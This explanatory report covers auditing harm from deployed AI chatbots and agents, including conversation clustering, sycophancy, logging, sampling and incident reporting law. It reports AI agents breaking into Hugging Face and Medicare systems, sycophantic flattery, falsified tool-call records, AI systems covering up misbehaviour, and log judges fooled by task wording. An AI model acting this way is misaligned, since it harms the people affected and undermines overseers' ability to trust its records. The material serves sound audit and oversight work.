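A company holds far more conversations than donors could supply, but its users have not agreed to let an auditor read them. A tool called Clio lets people read summaries instead of most of the conversations. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group.

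In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team was looking for a harm they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, or their judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the team mainly measured the potential for this harm. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated that potential in the rest, from none to severe.

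Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

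The grouping also revealed a pattern that nobody had defined. The researchers were looking for users who treated the chatbot as an authority, but in some of the conversations their classifier flagged, users did the reverse and required the chatbot to address them as "Master".

These rates are rough. The stronger model came within one step of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-step scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would also be within one step of every rating except "severe". The screening model missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't detect harm that a user mentioned later or never mentioned.

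An auditor looking for unlisted harm should cluster a random sample of conversations before applying any classifier, since screening for one harm discards evidence of others. Even then, a harm that appears in three conversations out of a million will probably be lost in a larger cluster. The method also requires access to the company's data. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so an auditor with access to another company's conversations could repeat the analysis on them.

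### A model update that users liked

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had run four kinds of check before the launch.

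| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
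| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers found it slightly off |

None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

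OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training the update, and then relied partly on the same kind of rating to judge it in the trial with users. Because the model had been trained to win approval, its good ratings were weak evidence that it was good for users. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

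Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They did so less often than average when they seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and in these cases they often expressed regret. Auditors can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice at the time, but users who have been deceived may rate the conversation highly.

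The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes how public criticism preceded the update's withdrawal. OpenAI was also monitoring early use and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Detection took only about three days because anyone could see the flattery in an ordinary chat. Harm that builds up over months, like rent arrears, would not have appeared in one weekend's feedback.

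OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a risk but had not forecast how much harm it would cause, so the harm from flattery itself counts as misestimated rather than unmodelled. Harm to people who relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice is a stronger example of unmodelled harm, because the company said that this use had not been a primary focus.

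OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed. In most of the dated cases that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the harm began between April and September 2025. They note that OpenAI acknowledged the faulty update in April and introduced memory across chats the same month. But the update was in use for less than a week, so it can hardly explain six months of cases by itself, and growing use of chatbots could produce the same pattern.

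### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of mental distress in a given week. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the 800 million weekly users that the company reported at the time.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
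|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of distress, reviewed them with outside experts and used a system that flags matching conversations. It warned that small differences in method can greatly change the results for such rare events. If 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users, then among a million users it would flag 180 correctly and 500 wrongly, or about 0.07%. If the true share were 0.14%, a system that caught half the cases and had no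 false alarms would also flag 0.07%. The announcement gives neither the system's error rates nor any correction for them, so readers can't tell how far the true share might be from the estimate.

Outsiders could not check the figures because they had neither the conversations nor the flagging system. Checking them would require independent clinicians to read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI-associated psychosis is a distinct condition, points out that the figures don't distinguish psychosis from AI-associated delusions. They also don't separate harm ChatGPT caused from illness users already had. Separating the two would require a baseline, such as the rate of the same signs among similar people who don't use chatbots.

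The paper appeared in August 2026 and still relied on the 2025 estimates. Newer figures might not be comparable, because OpenAI expects its definitions and tools to change. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline events with independent researchers and public health authorities, and to open their measurement methods to scrutiny.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in real traffic, but it gave no absolute rates. On a test of difficult mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company made these tests deliberately hard and their error rates don't represent average traffic. An auditor therefore can't multiply the remaining 8% by 560,000 users to estimate how many people received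 a bad answer.

### Harm that depends on the user's history

*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* argues against relying on simulated users. According to the paper, many existing audits rest on three assumptions: that auditors can specify harms without observing real use, that members of a group experience harm alike, and that what counts as harm stays the same. But someone who at first welcomes food recommendations from their own culture may later find them stereotyped, and another person from the same culture may never mind them.

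The paper argues that if a system had to learn what each user finds harmful, people would have to suffer the harm before they could correct it. Those whose preferences differ most from the system's defaults would have to make the most corrections and disclose the most about themselves. The paper proposes letting users mark harmful moments during a conversation, explain them if they wish, and adopt or amend descriptions of harm that other people have written. An auditor with access to this feedback would have a continuing supply of accounts of harm in users' own words. However, the company would have to build the feature, and people who distrust the company might not use it.

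The paper offers an argument but no new data, and it covers only harms that people recognise. In the Claude conversations, most users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still held them, so they would have seen no harm to mark.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella provide evidence from real use that a user's history affects how risky a health conversation is. Their model rated each conversation a second time after reading what the user had revealed in earlier ones. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had seemed safe were now rated unsafe for that user. For example, advice about fasting or heavy lifting carries little risk for a healthy adult but could be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. Fitness conversations went from among the safest to among the riskiest.

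A quarter of the seemingly safe conversations is about 20% of all conversations. That is more than the net rise, so the extra information must also have made some advice look safer. Even so, a language model that has just read about someone's illnesses may become more cautious about everything. An auditor could test for this by giving the model a different user's history and checking whether the ratings still rise.

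### Estimating what is still unseen

Every search has to stop at some point, and an auditor needs some idea of what it has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Let *N* be the number of harmful cases found so far, and *f*1 the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Then:

Probability that the next harmful case is of a new kind ≈ *f*1 / *N*

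If five kinds of harm appear only once among 50 harmful cases, the estimated chance that the next harmful case will be of a new kind is 5/50, or 10%. This is because a case picked at random from the 50 has a 5 in 50 chance of being the only one of its kind, and therefore new to someone who had seen only the other 49. The next case should be new about as often.

The rule also works for groups of people and for routes to harm. Suppose an auditor interviews 50 of the 300 evicted households and sorts them by the reason their payment was late. Four reasons account for 45 households, and five others account for one each. By the rule's estimate, about 25 of the remaining 250 evictions happened for reasons the auditor has not yet found. The rule estimates the share of cases, not the number of kinds, so those 25 households could all share one reason or have 25 different ones. It also doesn't measure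 severity, so the unseen kinds could include the worst.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent random draws from a fixed mix of kinds. Complaints often break this assumption because a news story can bring in many similar cases at once, and a new version of a system can change the mix. The estimate also applies only to cases that the same search could find. If the auditor met all 50 households through a tenants' group, the auditor would learn little about evicted people who never contacted one.

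The small sample also makes the estimate uncertain. A different 50 households could plausibly have produced two or eight reasons that appeared only once, which would have made the estimate 4% or 16%. Even an estimate of zero would not prove that the search was complete, because a random sample of 50 would have a 58% chance of missing a reason that applied to three of the 300 evictions.

The estimate also depends on how the auditor defines a kind. If the auditor merged the five reasons that each appeared once into "problems with documents", no kind would have only one case, and the estimate would fall to zero. If every household's story counted as its own kind, the estimate would be 100%. Moore and colleagues made a similar choice when they reduced their list from 53 codes to 28, and the rule could give different results for the two lists. One mislabelled case can also distort the estimate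 by creating a kind that doesn't exist. The clinicians who coded the 185 accounts of chatbot harm agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions.

The auditor can limit this problem by writing the sorting rule before collecting cases. For instance, two evictions could count as different kinds of harm if the office would have to make different changes to prevent them. Two people should sort the cases independently, and the auditor should publish estimates for both broad and narrow kinds. An estimate of 2% for broad kinds and 10% for narrow ones would suggest that more interviews would mostly uncover variants of known problems.

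## The records an auditor needs

To count evictions among people who applied to the benefits office, an auditor has to match the office's applicant list to the housing court's files. Other calculations need other records, usually held by several organisations. The table lists the minimum records needed to measure a harm gap and attribute it to a system. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, and outcome linkage means joining records of what a system did to records of what later happened to the person.

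| Record | Question it answers | Usual holder | What an auditor can't calculate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration version | Which version made this decision? | Developer | Harm rates before and after an update |
| Inputs and outputs | What did the system receive and produce? | Operator, or the developer if it hosts the system | The system's error rate |
| Tool calls | What did the system do in other software? | Operator and the tools' suppliers | Harm done through actions |
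| Human overrides | Did staff change the result? | Operator | The share of errors that staff catch |
| Exposure counts | How often could harm have occurred? | Operator | Any harm rate |
| Outcome linkage | What later happened to the person? | Courts, hospitals, other agencies | Realised harm outside the system |
| Complaints | What did affected people report? | Operator, advice centres | The chance that the next complaint is of a new kind |
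| Changes to safeguards | Which protections were working at the time? | Developer and operator | The effect of adding or removing a safeguard |
| Original forecast | What harm did the developer expect? | Developer | The harm gap and its two parts |

An auditor needs to know which version of the system made each decision, because missing version numbers can hide the cause of a harm. Suppose the benefits office installed an update halfway through the year, and the system wrongly refused 400 of the 50,000 households that applied before it (0.8%) and 1,000 of the 50,000 that applied after it (2%). An auditor without version numbers would see only the yearly average of 1.4%.

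*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of harm by AI agents into design choices (such as the training data), conditions of use (such as a web page with hidden instructions) and errors in how the agent handled the task. It then lists the records that could help investigators identify each cause. In one example, a customer-service agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking up a customer's orders. The model would seem poor to an investigator who read only the conversation, but the tool's error messages would show that the lookup was blocked.

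They also want developers to keep software versions and random seeds, so that investigators can rerun the same system, and to record each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Their purpose is to explain single incidents, so their list doesn't include the original forecast, the later outcomes or a count of uses that went well. An auditor who wants a harm rate or a harm gap has to ask for those as well.

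All this is hard to get. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, collects the obstacles from three workshops and 87 papers. Logs are often scattered across many servers and companies. The correct answers that an evaluator would compare with a system's outputs may arrive late, cost too much or not exist, and some effects appear only after long tracking. The report describes what practitioners said and wrote, so it doesn't measure how common each problem is.

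The benefits office's vendor might hold the scores, the office itself the staff decisions, and a bank the payment dates. An auditor can join these easily if all three use the same case number. Court files don't include that number, so the auditor would have to match names and addresses, which can miss some households and wrongly link others. Suppose the matching finds 240 of the 300 evicted households and wrongly links 100 others who share a name with someone in the files. The total of 340 is close to the true count of 300, but nearly a third of the households on the list were never evicted. The auditor should check a sample of matches by hand before using the list to decide who receives compensation.

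### What activity logs leave out

An activity log records a system's inputs, outputs and actions. For an evicted household, the office's log would accurately show an uncertain score, a manual check and an approval, but it would not include the eviction.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured how much harm can be missing from the log when an AI agent operates a computer. The study used two AI judges with the same model and the same list of harm types. One judge read the log of what the agent did and said. The other couldn't see the log but could inspect the files, browser data and other contents of the computer environment afterwards. Both judges gave a verdict on 127 runs in which the agent had done harm.

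| | Found in the environment | Missed in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the log | 66 | 10 |
| Missed in the log | 33 | 18 |

The log revealed 60% of the harms, the environment 78%, and the two together 86%. In one run, the agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy, and the log recorded this as an ordinary file change. In most of the harms that only the log revealed, the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. The environment judge could miss deletions because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. An auditor therefore needs a copy of the environment from before the run to see what was deleted.

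In a real audit, nobody would know about the 18 harms that both judges missed. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the number of harms that only the first judge found by the number that only the second found, then divide by the number that both found. This gives 33 × 10 / 66, or 5. The estimate is far too low because the calculation assumes that the judges miss harms independently, and some harms were hard for either judge to detect. Auditors who use this calculation should expect it to understate what they have missed.

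Checking the environment also raised more false alarms: the log judge wrongly flagged 6 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 15 for the two judges together. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence did not solve this, because it investigated less once it had an account of what happened, making 12.6 tool calls per run compared with 24.1 for the judge that saw only the environment. Auditors should therefore have separate people or systems examine the two kinds of evidence and compare their conclusions afterwards.

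The percentages depend heavily on the tasks, many of which researchers designed to provoke harm. The judge that read the log found only 23% of harms in a web-browser environment but 67% in a desktop environment, where it did slightly better than inspection. Human raters labelled the desktop runs by reading the logs, which may have favoured the log judge.

An auditor who reads actions one at a time can miss violations even when the list of actions is complete. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 cases in which an agent's last action looked routine but broke company policy because of earlier events. For example, an agent might send a marketing draft to an outside platform after copying internal prices into it. An AI auditor detected 9% of the violations when it saw only the last action, and 96% when it also had the earlier steps and records such as approvals. The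 gap is large partly because Cong and colleagues chose cases in which the last action looked routine, but the result still shows that an operator who keeps only final outputs may destroy evidence an auditor needs.

### Records written by the system under audit

Auditors often receive reports that mix observations with conclusions. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested how AI auditors handle such reports. The study simulated a six-step supply chain, with a different AI agent handling each step, and introduced a fault at one of the first five steps. The agents worked for one, three or six companies. Each agent could report a problem and name a suspected origin. A separate AI model then acted as auditor and gave its own conclusion about the origin.

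In 95% of runs, the auditor chose a step that one of the agents had suggested. With one of the two models that Arslan used for the agents, no agent suggested the true origin in about 60% of runs. In those runs, the auditor was right 4.1% of the time, below the 20% that guessing would give. When it read the original documents instead of the reports, it was right 60.3% of the time.

Arslan then deleted the field in which agents named a suspected origin, leaving their observations unchanged. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% in runs where no agent had suggested the true origin, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% in runs where an agent had. On these figures, deleting the field improves overall accuracy if the agents miss the true origin in more than about 26% of runs. In a second simulation, of software delivery, the gain was larger and there was no clear loss.

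The auditors in these experiments were AI models, so the size of the effect may not apply to people. But both human and AI auditors can easily guard against it by reading the original documents and writing down a conclusion before opening anyone else's. At the benefits office, staff might record "applicant sent documents late" as the reason for every slow decision. An auditor who started with that field could blame the applicants for a queue that the system created.

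The wording of a task can also affect whether a judge detects harm from the log. Setia and colleagues had an agent take the same harmful action under different instructions. When they told the agent to produce a report confirming compliance, the log judge detected the harm in 4 of 6 runs. When they also described the action as authorised, the log judge detected it in 1 of 6. The judge that inspected the environment detected it in all 6 runs in both cases. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance, but an operator who wanted a clean audit could easily write such instructions.

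### Logs that reveal tampering

Someone may also alter a log after the event. In an append-only log, the software allows new entries but no changes or deletions. This prevents accidental changes and changes by ordinary users, but an administrator who controls the storage may be able to rewrite the log. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect such a change. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint.

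At the benefits office, it would work like this:

1. The system writes the first entry, such as an application's score, and the software calculates its fingerprint.
2. For each later entry, the software calculates a fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together. In symbols, *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is the entry and *H* is the hash function.
3. Every evening, the office sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor, who stores it with the date.
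4. When an audit begins, the auditor obtains the full log and recalculates the fingerprints from the first entry onwards.
5. If the results match the stored fingerprints, nobody has changed, removed or reordered any entry covered by them. If someone altered entry 500, every fingerprint from that point on would differ.

The protection depends on the evening deliveries, because if the office kept all the fingerprints itself, it could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The office can still alter entries made since the last delivery, so auditors should ask for more frequent deliveries where the stakes are higher.

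Recalculating a whole log takes time and exposes every entry to the auditor. A more elaborate version arranges the fingerprints in a tree, where each one summarises the two below it and the one at the top covers the whole log. The office can then prove that an application is in a log of 100,000 by supplying that entry and 17 fingerprints.

None of this makes the original entries true or complete. If the system records a false score, the fingerprints will preserve it, and they can't reveal a refusal that the software never recorded. An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a count from elsewhere, such as the number of decision letters sent. To test whether entries are true, the auditor needs a second record that the system can't write to, such as one kept by the payment software.

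This separation is becoming more important. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, argued in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants companies to treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Earlier that year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

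### What a sample can rule out

Even with perfect logs, an auditor can usually read only a sample. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no harm. If the true rate of harmful conversations is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^3000. Statisticians usually report the highest *p* for which this chance is at least 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05 gives almost exactly 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

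Under the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/*n*. For a sample of 3,000 conversations, that limit is 0.1%, so a chatbot with a billion conversations could still have about a million harmful ones. Finding one harmful conversation in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Lowering the limit by reading more conversations takes a lot of time. At two minutes each, 3,000 conversations take 100 hours. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require reading three million conversations, which would take 100,000 hours, so the auditor would have to rely on an AI system to do most of the reading.

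The rule also assumes that readers recognise every harmful case and that the conversations are independent. If readers notice only half of the harmful cases, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 conversations came from 300 people, and harm depends mostly on the person, the effective sample size is closer to 300 and the limit rises to about 1%. Missing logs can raise the limit even more, because every lost conversation could have been harmful. If the operator lost the records of 10% of conversations, the overall rate could be as high as 10.1%.

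When an auditor suspects where the harm is, sampling more heavily there saves effort. Suppose 5,000 applications at the benefits office waited more than two months, and they include all 300 that ended in eviction. A random sample of 500 from the whole year would contain one or two evicted households on average, while 500 from the slow group would contain about 30. The auditor can multiply that count by ten to estimate the number of evictions in the slow group. But sampling only the slow group would miss any harm among applicants who received a quick decision, so part of the sample should still come from the whole year.

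### Retention, privacy and cost

Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone discovers the harm. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved business customers to store nothing by default, which could make a full investigation impossible.

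Thirty days is too short a retention period for harm that develops slowly. Suppose a household is evicted five months after applying, the court releases its files two months later, and matching them takes another month. The auditor identifies the household in month eight, seven months after the office deleted the log. Retention periods should therefore cover the time a harm takes to develop plus the detection lag (the time between a harmful event and its discovery by someone able to act on it). Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when agents help people make financial decisions.

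One objection to keeping these records is privacy. A log of benefit applications contains details of illness, debt and family life, and the longer an office keeps it, the greater the risk that someone will misuse or steal it. Removing names isn't enough. Rao, Keller and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can help outsiders identify users. They also note that the law may forbid companies to share personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers may prevent sharing.

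Operators can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. Exposure counts, version numbers and changes to safeguards contain little or no personal information, so an office could keep them for years. It could also keep only a fingerprint of each personal record in the tamper-evident log and store the record elsewhere. If the software adds a secret random number to each record before calculating the fingerprint, the office can later delete both the record and the number without breaking the log's chain, and the remaining fingerprint would not reveal the record's contents.

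Ezell and colleagues recommend including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators more complete logs on request. For the most sensitive material, such as the model itself, they suggest on-site access or restricted connections. An outcome match could limit access in a similar way. A statistics agency could join the benefits list to the court files and give the auditor only totals and a case number for each match.

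An auditor who holds such records also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

The cost of an audit depends on how much the auditor examines. The AI auditor that Cong and colleagues tested cost an estimated $0.0028 per action and usually added less than half a second, though one action in 20 took at least 1.9 seconds. If each of the 100,000 benefit applications involved 20 recorded actions, checking them all would cost $5,600 a year. Inspecting the environment costs more. In Setia and colleagues' study, it averaged $0.51 per run with one judge model and under $0.04 with a cheaper one. These figures cover only computing, and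 an auditor would also have to pay for staff, secure premises and joining records.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after it goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and operators, which the Act calls providers and deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, set a different rule.

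These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including benefits. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The six-month minimum would have expired two months before the auditor in the earlier example identified the evicted household. Article 12 covers events in the system's operation, so an office could comply fully and have no record of any eviction. An auditor would still need a legal way to obtain the court's files.

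The Act leaves technical details, such as the format of a log, largely to standards. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, had reached the draft stage by 2025. In the NIST workshops that year, practitioners complained that they had no standards to check their monitoring against. Rao, Keller and colleagues also cite an analysis that found the international standards it assessed use "AI system" in a different sense from the AI Act. A log that met one of those standards might therefore leave out components that the Act covers.

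### Six days at OpenAI

A recent investigation shows how much of this evidence an outside team can get from a willing company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

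On 28 July, METR published a proposal on what outside investigators need after such incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, were then able to do at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Access to one model, but not to the one behind about 95% of the agents |
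| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The proposal allowed for narrower investigations that could establish basic facts sooner, and the OpenAI investigation was one of these. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The team had detailed records of what the agents did but no mandate to link them to losses, so the report does not estimate the harm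 to Hugging Face.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can't show how many agents stayed out of it. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It found these by searching for agents that used a particular message board, whether or not they joined the attack. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from the board, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

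The team tested coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. If it had traced all 100, the rule of three would put the share of messages from missing agents below about 3%. Because many transcripts had gaps, the team estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. This check couldn't reveal messages sent elsewhere, though scans of the transcripts suggested there were few.

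At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, showed a different tool call from the one the agent had made. All the examples the team found were small, obvious tests, but its search missed at least one known case, and subtler falsification would have been harder to find. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because the entries were false when the system first recorded them.

Most transcripts were too long to read in the time available, so the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse them with AI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, about 100,000 times what Cong and colleagues' auditor cost per action, although a transcript can contain many actions. The model used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and an error it made left a large amount of data out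 of an early chart. An auditor in this position should have a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis and check a random sample of the findings by hand.

Critics said the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One argued that the report was not independent, because OpenAI could redact it and would decide whether to invite the investigators back. Others replied that OpenAI had twice given the team more data when asked, and that even a limited outside report was better than the company's account alone.

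METR took no payment apart from the credits. It stated that its report disclosed any removal by OpenAI that was important to the conclusions. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR also acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

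The statement about redactions only partly answers the criticism, because it can't cover questions the team had no permission to investigate. METR did list the excluded topics, so readers can see those limits. Future auditors could also agree in advance to publish every request for records that the company refuses.

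## Incident reports and what they leave out

Outsiders learned how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure. California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An auditor who relied on reports under that law would have missed it. Incident reports are still the easiest evidence of harm to obtain, so an auditor needs to know which cases they omit and how many.

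### Where cases drop out

Before a harmful event appears in a public database, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, decide that it is reportable, file a report and publish it. Cases can drop out at each step.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency in charge did not notice. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive later agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack on its systems, but KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until days later. California officials then concluded that their law did not cover the attack.

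Companies may also fail to file the reports the law requires. Mission Local quotes the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public can't check, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests.

These losses multiply. If 60% of cases got past each of the five points, fewer than 8% would reach the database. For the benefits office, that would be about 23 of the 300 evictions.

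Incident databases are also more likely to miss some kinds of harm than others. A car crash is sudden and visible, and the machine involved is obvious. An eviction comes months after the late payment, and the court file lists unpaid rent as the reason. A database can therefore misrepresent the mix of harms as well as their number. This weakens Rao and colleagues' comparison of the risks in model cards with the AI Incident Database, because journalists can spot a fake video more easily than a biased score.

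### Collections built from the news

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors decide which to include. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. This definition includes harms that the developer's models missed. But the editors work from public reports, mostly in the media, so the database leaves out harms that no one has written about.

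The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles about AI harms and group those that describe the same event. The software covers far more articles than volunteers could read, but it produces some wrong classifications and duplicates. The European Commission wants to align its own incident monitoring with the OECD's, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

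Neither collection is likely to contain the evictions. A local newspaper might cover one family's eviction without mentioning software. If a national newspaper then exposed all 300, each collection could reasonably record a single incident. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. More harm could explain the rise, but so could more use of AI or more journalists covering it.

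### Legal duties to report

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, because companies know about events that never reach the news. The table compares four sets of reporting rules.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories that make the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
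| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same definition as California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
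| Main recipient | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Status in late 2026 | Waiting for the high-risk rules | In use | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Published counts | None yet | No duty to publish | First anonymised summary due from 1 January 2027 | None yet |

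The European definition depends mainly on the outcome. It covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", which can include harm the developer did not model. The evictions might count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, at least where the law sets a deadline for payment. A near miss would not count, because the harm has to occur.

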